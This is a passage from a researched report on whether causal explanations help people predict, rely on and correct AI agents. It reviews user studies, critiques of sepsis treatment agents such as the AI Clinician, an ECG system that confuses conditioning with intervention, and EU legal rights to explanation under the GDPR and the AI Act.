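The theorems also don't make causal knowledge easier to obtain. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. An agent trained only on the clinic's records might conclude either that the drug lowers pressure or that it raises it, and extracting the agent's model would not reveal which was true.

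## Whether causal explanations help people predict and correct agents

A correct causal model helps an overseer only if the overseer can use the explanations that come from it. A doctor who reads why the blood-pressure agent recommended 10 units could benefit in four ways, and each needs its own test:

- Liking: the doctor finds the explanation satisfying, or trusts the agent more.
- Prediction: the doctor can tell what the agent will do next, or what goal it is pursuing.
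- Appropriate reliance: the doctor follows the agent's good recommendations and overrides its bad ones.
- Catching errors: the doctor works out what went wrong and how to correct it.

People may like an explanation without being able to use it to predict or correct the agent. A doctor, for example, may like an explanation that hides a mistake. Being able to predict an agent also doesn't guarantee that people can correct it. A doctor who has learned that the agent always lowers the dose for patients over 80 can predict its recommendations without noticing that the rule harms some of those patients.

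Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included user testing. For reinforcement learning agents, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in 16 of 74 papers.

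### What people like

Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people simulated clips of a car on a highway and asked them to rank seven explanations of what it did. Four came from a causal analysis of the car's planner, and three came from older methods that rely on rules of thumb. When two explanations used the same kind of information, people preferred the causal one. The kind of information also mattered, since people preferred an older method that cited the current traffic to causal explanations that cited rewards or transition probabilities.

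In one example, the older method explained that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is more relevant but also longer, and people tend to rate longer explanations more highly.

In a study of CEMA, which explains a self-driving car's actions by rerunning the car in simulated traffic, 200 people rated its explanations alongside the best ones that other people had written. CEMA's explanations were rated at least as highly. People who had seen explanations also trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who hadn't. The study didn't vary how well the car drove, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

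People seem to want explanations that describe an agent's purpose. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people explain a car's behaviour in short driving scenes and 382 others rate the explanations. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases such as "in order to". The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the higher its ratings for quality and trust. It made no difference whether the people writing the explanations thought a person or a computer was driving.

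Raters liked counterfactual explanations slightly less, but the researchers had asked only for ones that describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. An example is "Without the pedestrians, the car would not have stopped," which requires only the car's policy. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also a counterfactual, but it gives the car's reason for stopping and requires a model of the road.

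People's preference for explanations that cite a purpose is a risk for oversight, because an explanation like those from the hand-drawn StarCraft graph can cite a sensible purpose that the agent never had.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Madumal and colleagues tested their StarCraft explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations, and another learned only which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two saw the causal chain from the action to the goal, one in a simpler version and the other in a more detailed one. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

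| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 | 0.097 |

The simpler causal chain also beat the relevant-variable explanation, with a p-value of 0.034. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, and people without explanations scored barely higher. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the scores corresponded to 68% correct predictions with the simpler causal chain and 53% with no explanation.

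This is evidence that causal explanations can help people predict an agent, but it comes from groups of 30 and a much simplified game. The relevant-variable explanations left out the agent's goal, so a sentence stating the goal, with no causal model behind it, might have helped just as much. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. That is not a failure if the agent played poorly, as the researchers suggest it may have.

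Warren and colleagues compared causal and counterfactual explanations. They gave 127 people a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. Participants predicted the app's decisions in 40 cases, with feedback and an explanation after each one, and then in 40 more without either.

| Group | Example | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 5, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
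| Causal | John was over the limit because he drank 5 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | John was over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations made significantly better predictions than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw causal explanations didn't differ significantly in accuracy from either group, but they were much less satisfied and trusting than those who saw counterfactuals. Anyone judging the explanations by satisfaction alone would therefore greatly overestimate the difference in how much the causal and counterfactual groups learned.

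The experiment provides little evidence about causal models, however. Its "causal" explanations name one input after the word "because", and its counterfactuals change one input to the app's formula. Both describe the decision rule, but the counterfactuals also give a value that would have changed the result.

An agent's goal is harder to work out than the result of a formula. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

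| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with it they did little better than guessing. Even when they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 21% of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the agent's goal was to die, people who saw its map most often concluded that it wanted to eat dots.

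None of these four methods uses a causal model, so the study can't show whether a causal model would have done better. It shows that participants' ratings are a poor substitute for a test, and suggests that watching what an agent does next in a similar case may be the most useful explanation of it.

### When a language model is the judge

Gyevnár and colleagues reported strong results for AXIS, in which a language model chooses what to change in a driving simulation, but they tested it without human participants. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the explanations and used them to predict what the car would do.

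Compared with explanations written without the simulator, AXIS raised the judge's correctness ratings by at least 7.7% for all five models that wrote explanations. With GPT-4.1, the rating rose from 3.00 to 3.23 out of 5. The judge's accuracy in predicting the car's goal rose by at least 23% for four of the models and stayed the same for the fifth.

Accuracy in predicting the next action rose for two models but fell for three, to between 45% and 55%. With no explanation, it was 53%. Each model's accuracy figures have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

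The comparison also favoured AXIS because the researchers used whichever of its drafts the judge had scored highest, but made no such selection among the explanations written without the simulator.

A language model may also judge explanations by different criteria than people do. The judge often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, details a passenger might find tedious. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge these biases and call for a study with people.

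### Knowing when the agent is wrong

A person over-relies on an agent by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that reduces one error can increase the other. Suppose the blood-pressure agent recommends the right dose for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor choosing alone would be right 80% of the time. If the doctor accepts every recommendation, 90 patients get the right dose.

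Suppose explanations lead the doctor to override half of the 10 bad doses. If the doctor also overrides 5 good ones, 93 patients get the right dose, but if the doctor overrides 30 good ones, only 88 do. A study that reports only how many bad recommendations people rejected could present the second case as a success.

There is little evidence that causal explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) mentions an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong and so reduced blind reliance. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules, which explain why the app gave one recommendation and not another, felt they understood the app better. But they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow that advice even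 when it was wrong.

Research on AI explanations in general gives little reason to expect large benefits. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of many experiments on classification tasks. People did better with an AI that gave explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason, and the type of explanation hardly mattered. A later version (Haag, 2026) covers 4,589 participants and compares people who had explainable AI support with people who had none, so the measured gains include any benefit from the AI's predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains.

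The task may matter more than the type of explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments with visual puzzles and with logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Explanations written by a language model were the most effective support for the logic questions, probably because a reader can check a logical argument step by step. A doctor can't check a claim about what 15 units would have done just by reading it.

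Only one of the studies described here asked people to work out why an agent had failed. In Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, an agent had to make coffee in a game resembling Minecraft. The researchers moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed or wasted time. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly.

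Participants then chose an object and what had happened to it from lists with 16 possible combinations. Those with the extra images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without. The advantage held for all four kinds of change, although even with the images only 27% of people noticed the removal of an object that wasn't needed for the recipe.

This is a large effect, but the task was much easier than real oversight. Participants knew that a change to the surroundings had made something go wrong. The researchers had deliberately trained the agents in surroundings that never changed, so the images tended to show the original layout, which participants could compare with the changed one. The images come from a model that infers earlier states from later ones, which is closer to backtracking than to an intervention. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust,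 even though they had just watched the agents perform badly.

None of these studies had people correct an agent and then checked whether the correction worked.

### The case against relying on explanations

A sceptic can accept all of these results and conclude that explanations are the wrong tool for oversight. If explanations help people little more than the AI's prediction alone, and sometimes make them more willing to follow bad advice, an organisation might do better to spend its money elsewhere.

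The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also argued that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

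Another option is to test outcomes. A hospital could compare outcomes for patients treated with and without the agent, check them for different groups and keep monitoring them. It would learn whether the agent helps even if nobody could explain the doses, and the tests wouldn't depend on a tired doctor noticing a mistake.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, raised a broader objection in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Oversight rules can then make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to the person who failed to stop it. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. A meta-analysis cited in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI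 synergy* (2025) supports these doubts. It found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Even a readable policy doesn't show what 10 units will do to the patient. Readable policies are also harder to obtain for agents that work from images or long conversations.

Outcome tests give averages for the conditions that someone thought to test. They can show that an agent does worse for patients with kidney disease, but not whether a different dose would have saved a particular patient or which part of the agent to change. An explanation can suggest what to test next.

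People working with AI may have performed poorly in experiments partly because of how researchers ran them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that researchers paid too little attention to whether participants could learn. A doctor who works with an agent for months and sees the results might learn when to distrust it, which a participant in a half-hour online study can't do.

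Green's objection is most serious for people who must approve decisions one at a time, such as a doctor who may give a patient the wrong dose after believing a wrong explanation. A developer investigating a failure can test an explanation by rerunning the agent, so a wrong one wastes some computing time. That defends explanations only when someone tests them, and it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands.

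### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could test whether causal models help people oversee agents by planting known faults in a simulated agent. Participants would supervise the agent through many cases, most of which it would handle correctly, without being told which ones it got wrong. Some faults would be in the agent's decision rule, such as ignoring kidney disease, and others in its model of the world, such as overestimating the drug's effect.

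The researchers would assign participants at random to groups that see:

- the agent's action alone;
- feature scores or a nearest counterfactual;
- an explanation from a correct causal model;
- an equally long and fluent explanation from a wrong causal model;
- a tool for rerunning the agent with one thing changed.

The group given explanations from an incorrect causal model matters most, because it shows whether people benefit from accurate causal information or just from explanations that sound causal. If this group did as well as the group given the correct model, the benefit would come from the style of the explanation. If it accepted more bad decisions than people given no explanation, the difference would also measure the harm an incorrect model can do.

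The main results would be how often participants override bad decisions and, separately, how often they override good ones. Participants would then identify the fault and propose a repair, which the researchers would test by running the repaired agent on new cases. Prediction would be a secondary measure. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if a test asks people to predict the agent's next action, the explanations they see cannot mention that action.

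Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose causal explanations raised the share of bad decisions that people catch from 40% to 50%. If each person saw one bad decision, the researchers would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several bad decisions would reduce that number, but if bad decisions became common, participants would start to expect them.

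The comparison should also include a team that spends the same time and money on one of the sceptics' alternatives, either testing the same agent automatically or replacing it with a readable policy. If that team prevented more bad decisions than the people with correct causal explanations, the sceptics would be right about this kind of agent, even if the explanations had helped.

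## Medicine: questioning a recommended diagnosis or treatment

Doctors can check an agent's explanation against what they know about the body. Suppose a patient has septic shock, in which a severe infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. An agent advises against raising the patient's vasopressor dose, and the doctor disagrees.

A why-explanation helps the doctor if it makes a claim she can check against the patient's physiology. She can compare "pressure will stay above 65 without a higher dose" with the last few hours' readings, but "blood pressure mattered most" is hard to dispute. A what-if explanation should compare treatments for this patient, such as more vasopressor or another litre of fluid. Recourse should name an action the staff can take, such as draining an abscess, and not just a laboratory value that would have changed the advice.

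*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives an example of a what-if that fails this test. A patient's organs fail, which stops the heart, and the patient dies. Deleting the cardiac arrest from the record may change a model's prediction from death to survival, but the failing organs would still have stopped the heart.

### What sepsis agents learn from records

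Agents that recommend treatment usually learn from hospital records, in which sicker patients tend to get stronger treatment. As in the blood-pressure clinic, this can make a useful drug look harmful. Near the end of life the pattern can reverse, because doctors may reduce treatment for a dying patient who has chosen comfort care, and the records often omit the reason.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known agent of this kind. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and, every four hours, chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward depends only on whether the patient survives. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on the records of 79,073 more from other hospitals. They estimated the value of its policy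 at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's advice. This could mean that the advice was good, or that patients with straightforward illnesses received typical doses and recovered, while patients with complications needed unusual ones.

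In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the agent from its published description, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also noticed that in the original results, a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors did.

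They put much of the blame on the evaluation, which gave most weight to cases where the agent would have acted as the doctors did. Suppose doctors treat ten desperately ill patients intensively and eight die. An agent that would have withheld treatment disagrees with the doctors in all ten cases, so these cases hardly affect its score, while the doctors' score includes all eight deaths. The four-hour steps can also mislead. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the doctor appears to have treated a healthy reading.

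Komorowski and colleagues used feature importance to argue that the agent relied on sensible clinical measurements. Jeter and colleagues object that ranking features across all patients doesn't explain any single dose. Blood pressure would also score high for an agent that withheld treatment whenever pressure fell.

The rebuilt agent used one-hour steps and sicker patients, so the original may not share all its faults. Festor, Jia and colleagues, a team that includes some of the agent's developers, later counted four kinds of hazardous decision at 984,269 points in patients' records (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). One was leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, and the original agent would have made 20,079. Retraining it with a penalty for these decisions reduced the number to 18,929.

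By this count, the agent made hazardous decisions no more often than the doctors, but the count covers only hazards that the researchers defined. When doctors left low blood pressure untreated, the patient tended to be less ill otherwise. Some of these doctors may have judged correctly that the patient could tolerate it.

### Audits of later agents

More recent audits show how an agent can copy a harmful pattern. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two sepsis agents by setting each patient's blood lactate to 15 levels, from low to extremely high, while leaving the rest of the record unchanged. High lactate is a warning sign in septic shock, and guidelines call for more treatment when it rises.

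The first agent, which imitates doctors and sees their earlier doses, reduced treatment by about 15% as lactate rose, then partly reversed the reduction at extreme levels. The second agent, which doesn't see earlier doses and gives less weight to common treatment choices during training, increased treatment by about 10%. The first agent had scored better on the standard measures, which don't include this kind of test.

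Ren and Liao attribute the first agent's behaviour to comfort care. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly because the records don't label comfort care. For the same reason, reweighting the recorded choices may not remove its influence from the second agent. The audit is an intervention on the software and needs no causal model of the patient, but the researchers needed medical knowledge to see that a falling dose was the wrong response.

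Confounding can also be mistaken for better treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained an agent on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were after three months. The agent appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002), and a standard check suggested that only a very strong hidden confounder could explain the result.

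But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). The original figure is therefore not evidence that the agent is better than the doctors, although it could still be slightly better, because the subtraction may also remove some real benefit.

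Developers still rely on past records as evidence for new agents. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* describes an agent that recommended vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, for 87% of patients, although doctors had given it to only 31%. Fewer patients died when their treatment followed the agent's rule, but this comparison has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language model that recommends treatment and was also evaluated on past records.

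### "If the QT interval were shortened"

When people ask what-if questions about a diagnosis, they can confuse a sign of a disease with its cause. *CARE-ECG* (Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The system is meant to answer questions such as whether the risk of a heart attack would fall if the QT interval were shorter. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate electrically and reset for the next beat.

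CARE-ECG produces a counterfactual in three steps.

1. A neural network compresses the recording into a set of numbers, and the system sorts each number into a band such as high or medium.
2. A causal graph, which starts from medical knowledge and is then fitted to data, gives the probability of each diagnosis for those bands.
3. The system searches for the smallest change to the bands that makes a chosen diagnosis the most likely one.

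The third step solves

minimise |Δ| subject to: the y with the highest P(y | e ⊕ Δ) is y*

where e is the evidence from the ECG, Δ is the set of changes, e ⊕ Δ is the evidence after those changes and y* is the chosen diagnosis.

Khatibi and colleagues call such changes interventions, but the formula has no do() operator. It conditions on the altered evidence to find the diagnosis that fits best. The system uses its causal graph here only for association.

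In an invented example, 20% of patients who arrive with chest pain are having a heart attack. A long QT interval appears in 60% of the patients having a heart attack and in 20% of the others. In this example, a heart attack can lengthen the interval, but a long interval doesn't cause heart attacks. One patient has a long interval.

| Question | Calculation | Probability of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
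| How likely is a heart attack, given the long interval? | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) | 43% |
| How likely would it be if the ECG had shown a normal interval? | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.64) | 11% |
| How likely would it be if a drug had shortened this patient's interval? | Same as the first row, since the interval isn't a cause | 43% |

CARE-ECG's method answers the second question. A doctor who mistook the 11% for the effect of a drug might correct the ECG and leave the artery blocked. In some other conditions, shortening the interval does help, because a long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and stopping a medicine that lengthens it can reduce that risk. The doctor can't tell from conditioning which situation applies.

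Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the changes as tests of the model's sensitivity and warn against reading them as treatments. They also say the network's numbers may not correspond to standard measurements such as the QT interval. If the numbers don't correspond, the system can't shorten the interval even within its own model.

With GPT-4 as its language model, CARE-ECG correctly answered 84% of expert-validated ECG questions, compared with 76% for the next best system. None of the tests checked whether a predicted effect would occur in a patient. The search is still useful for questioning a diagnosis, because if a small change in one measurement would reverse the diagnosis, the doctor has good reason to repeat the recording.

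### Changing the facts of a case

General language models can also propose changes that would lead to a different diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct, then answer the altered question.

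One question was about the first dose of heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient who weighed 50 kg. The correct dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. To make 3,000 units the correct dose, a model changed the weight to 100 kg, which was a valid answer. In another case, a model changed the sex of a patient with bowel disease from male to female, which did not affect the diagnosis.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the failures the change didn't alter the answer, and in 175 the model changed too much. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did best. It answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly, and 63.3% of its changes were valid. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, but only 10.0% of its changes were valid. The test was sometimes unfair because the target was always the first alternative answer, and there may be no small change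 that leads to it.

In a second test, the researchers put a phrase giving the patient's race and sex in front of each case. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This figure doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex:

- The phrase often gave the patient's age as 45, so one case began with a 45-year-old white man who was also a 25-year-old woman.
- The models' answers were partly random, so some would have changed without the phrase.
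- The rates reported for individual models average 36%, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall figure.

No clinician checked the results, and GPT-4o mini did most of the judging. The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. A better test would change only the race or sex stated in the case and repeat the unaltered case as a control.

### When the advice is wrong

An early experiment suggested that counterfactuals could help clinicians avoid following wrong AI advice. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew had seven therapists and ten laypeople assess the movements of stroke survivors with help from an AI. Counterfactual explanations reduced participants' reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted important features. The study was small, and its counterfactuals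 described changes to the model's input, not the effects of a treatment.

Studies of intensive care doctors have been less encouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors were asked to prescribe doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion influenced their prescriptions, but adding feature scores didn't increase that influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether the explanations had affected them.

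*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated ward in which doctors received safe or unsafe advice on sepsis treatment, with four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have noticed a problem without consulting the explanation to find out what it was.

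*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from other clinical studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did.

An agent can improve on current practice only by sometimes disagreeing with it, so rejecting all surprising advice would also reject the improvements. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors have to separate better ideas from harmful errors, often without an agreed right answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) therefore want researchers to measure what such tools contribute to realistic clinical work, not just whether doctors trust or follow them.

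### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for information that supports a doctor's own judgement. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some US software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses signals such as ECGs doesn't qualify for this exemption.

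In 2024, the US, Canadian and UK medical-device regulators published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should explain a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes many medical devices as high-risk. It requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system.

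None of these rules requires a causal model. A developer could describe the basis for a recommended sepsis dose by listing the inputs and their scores, but the doctor would still not know whether the dose was likely to help.

### Refusing a dose and testing one

Suppose a doctor is using the agent that reduces treatment as lactate rises. Feature scores would show that lactate influenced the dose, as any doctor would expect. If Ren and Liao are right, a causal explanation would show that doctors in the records gave less treatment because some patients had chosen comfort care. The doctor could then refuse the recommendation, because this patient wants full treatment. The developers could correct the agent by recording decisions about comfort care or by removing patients who chose it from the training data. However, somebody has to suspect the hidden cause before it can appear in an explanation.

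Other disagreements can't be settled by reasoning about physiology. The AI Clinician favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Fluid helps restore blood flow but too much can harm the lungs, so there are good arguments on both sides. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested the general strategy by randomly assigning 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to early vasopressors with less fluid, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors and less fluid (0.6% compared with 5.0%).

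This result is evidence against a large benefit from the treatment the AI Clinician generally recommends. But the agent also adjusts doses to each patient, and the trial didn't test that. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who do or don't see the agent's advice.

The agent's developers planned to work towards such a trial. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a study registration, describes a plan to test whether the agent could feasibly run in real time at the bedside in four UK intensive care units. As of June 2026, the registry record listed 64 expected participants and had last been updated in February 2023.

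## Law: the right to an explanation and the attribution of responsibility

Lawyers deal with explanations of automated decisions in two different situations. A person affected by an automated decision may have a right to know how it was made, so that they can contest it. The explanation mostly concerns how the software used their data. If an agent does harm, a court may have to decide who is responsible, which requires a view of what would have happened otherwise.

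### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15 in a case brought by a customer,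 but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert concluded that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores to compare with her own.

The Austrian court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form that lets them understand which of their data it used. The company must provide this even if its system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

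The judges added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. Their court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further, with the wording that such a statement "could in particular be appropriate". Neither wording requires counterfactuals, and the press release isn't binding.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved.

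### Which counterfactual is enough?

Suppose a scoring rule gives points for the district a customer lives in and for the years spent at one address. A customer has 52 points and needs 60. A better-rated district would add 10 points, so the nearest counterfactual is the same record with a different district. But if the customer moved there, they would lose the 8 points for years at their current address and end up with 54.

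On one reading of the judgment, the nearest counterfactual is enough. The judges wrote about variations in the data and said the right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. A customer whose record lists the wrong district needs to know that the district made the difference, and correcting the record wouldn't change the years at the address. An authority with access to the software can also run it to check the counterfactual, which matters when a company's explanation contradicts its decision. The procedure the company applied doesn't include a prediction about what would happen if the customer moved.

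The first argument for requiring a causal counterfactual is that the information must be "meaningful". Customers are likely to take a statement about districts as advice, and this one would lead them to move without any benefit. Second, Article 15 covers the consequences of the processing as well as its logic. Third, a customer who wants to argue that the district is a stand-in for ethnic origin needs to know how the two are related in the world, and running the software can't show that.

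The first of these readings fits the judgment better, since the judgment doesn't require a company to predict the effects of a customer's actions. But a single nearest counterfactual may not be enough. It mentions only the data that change, so the company could choose a true statement about districts to avoid revealing that its rule also uses the customer's sex. Listing all the data used, with the effect of varying each, would be closer to what the judges described. The company should also write "if our records had shown another district" rather than "if you moved", unless it has a causal model to support the advice.

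### Explanation and oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when an official makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

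The "role" of a system could mean its place in the procedure or its influence on the result. An official who sees a score and then refuses an application may have refused it anyway. To find out how often scores change decisions, an office could have officials record a provisional decision before they see the score. Article 86 doesn't require this, but without such evidence the office can't say much about the system's influence.

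The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, but not those for critical infrastructure. AI in medical devices generally comes under Annex I instead, so a patient treated on a sepsis agent's advice would usually not have this right. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in an opinion piece that the right may therefore have limited practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

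Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, also covers many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable supervisors to interpret and override a system's output, notice anomalies and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An explanation of the decision rule might satisfy the requirement about interpretation, but supervisors also need some idea of what effects to expect from an agent's actions if they are to notice unexpected ones.

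Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable in July 2026. The text signed by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates for high-risk systems.

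Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the amendments didn't postpone the chapter it is in. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't make much use of the right before then. Even after that, the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

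The right in the GDPR already applies, but its future wording is less certain. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a separate set of amendments. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the change.

### When several agents cause one harm

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most common test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, someone's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works badly when several agents contribute to the same harm.

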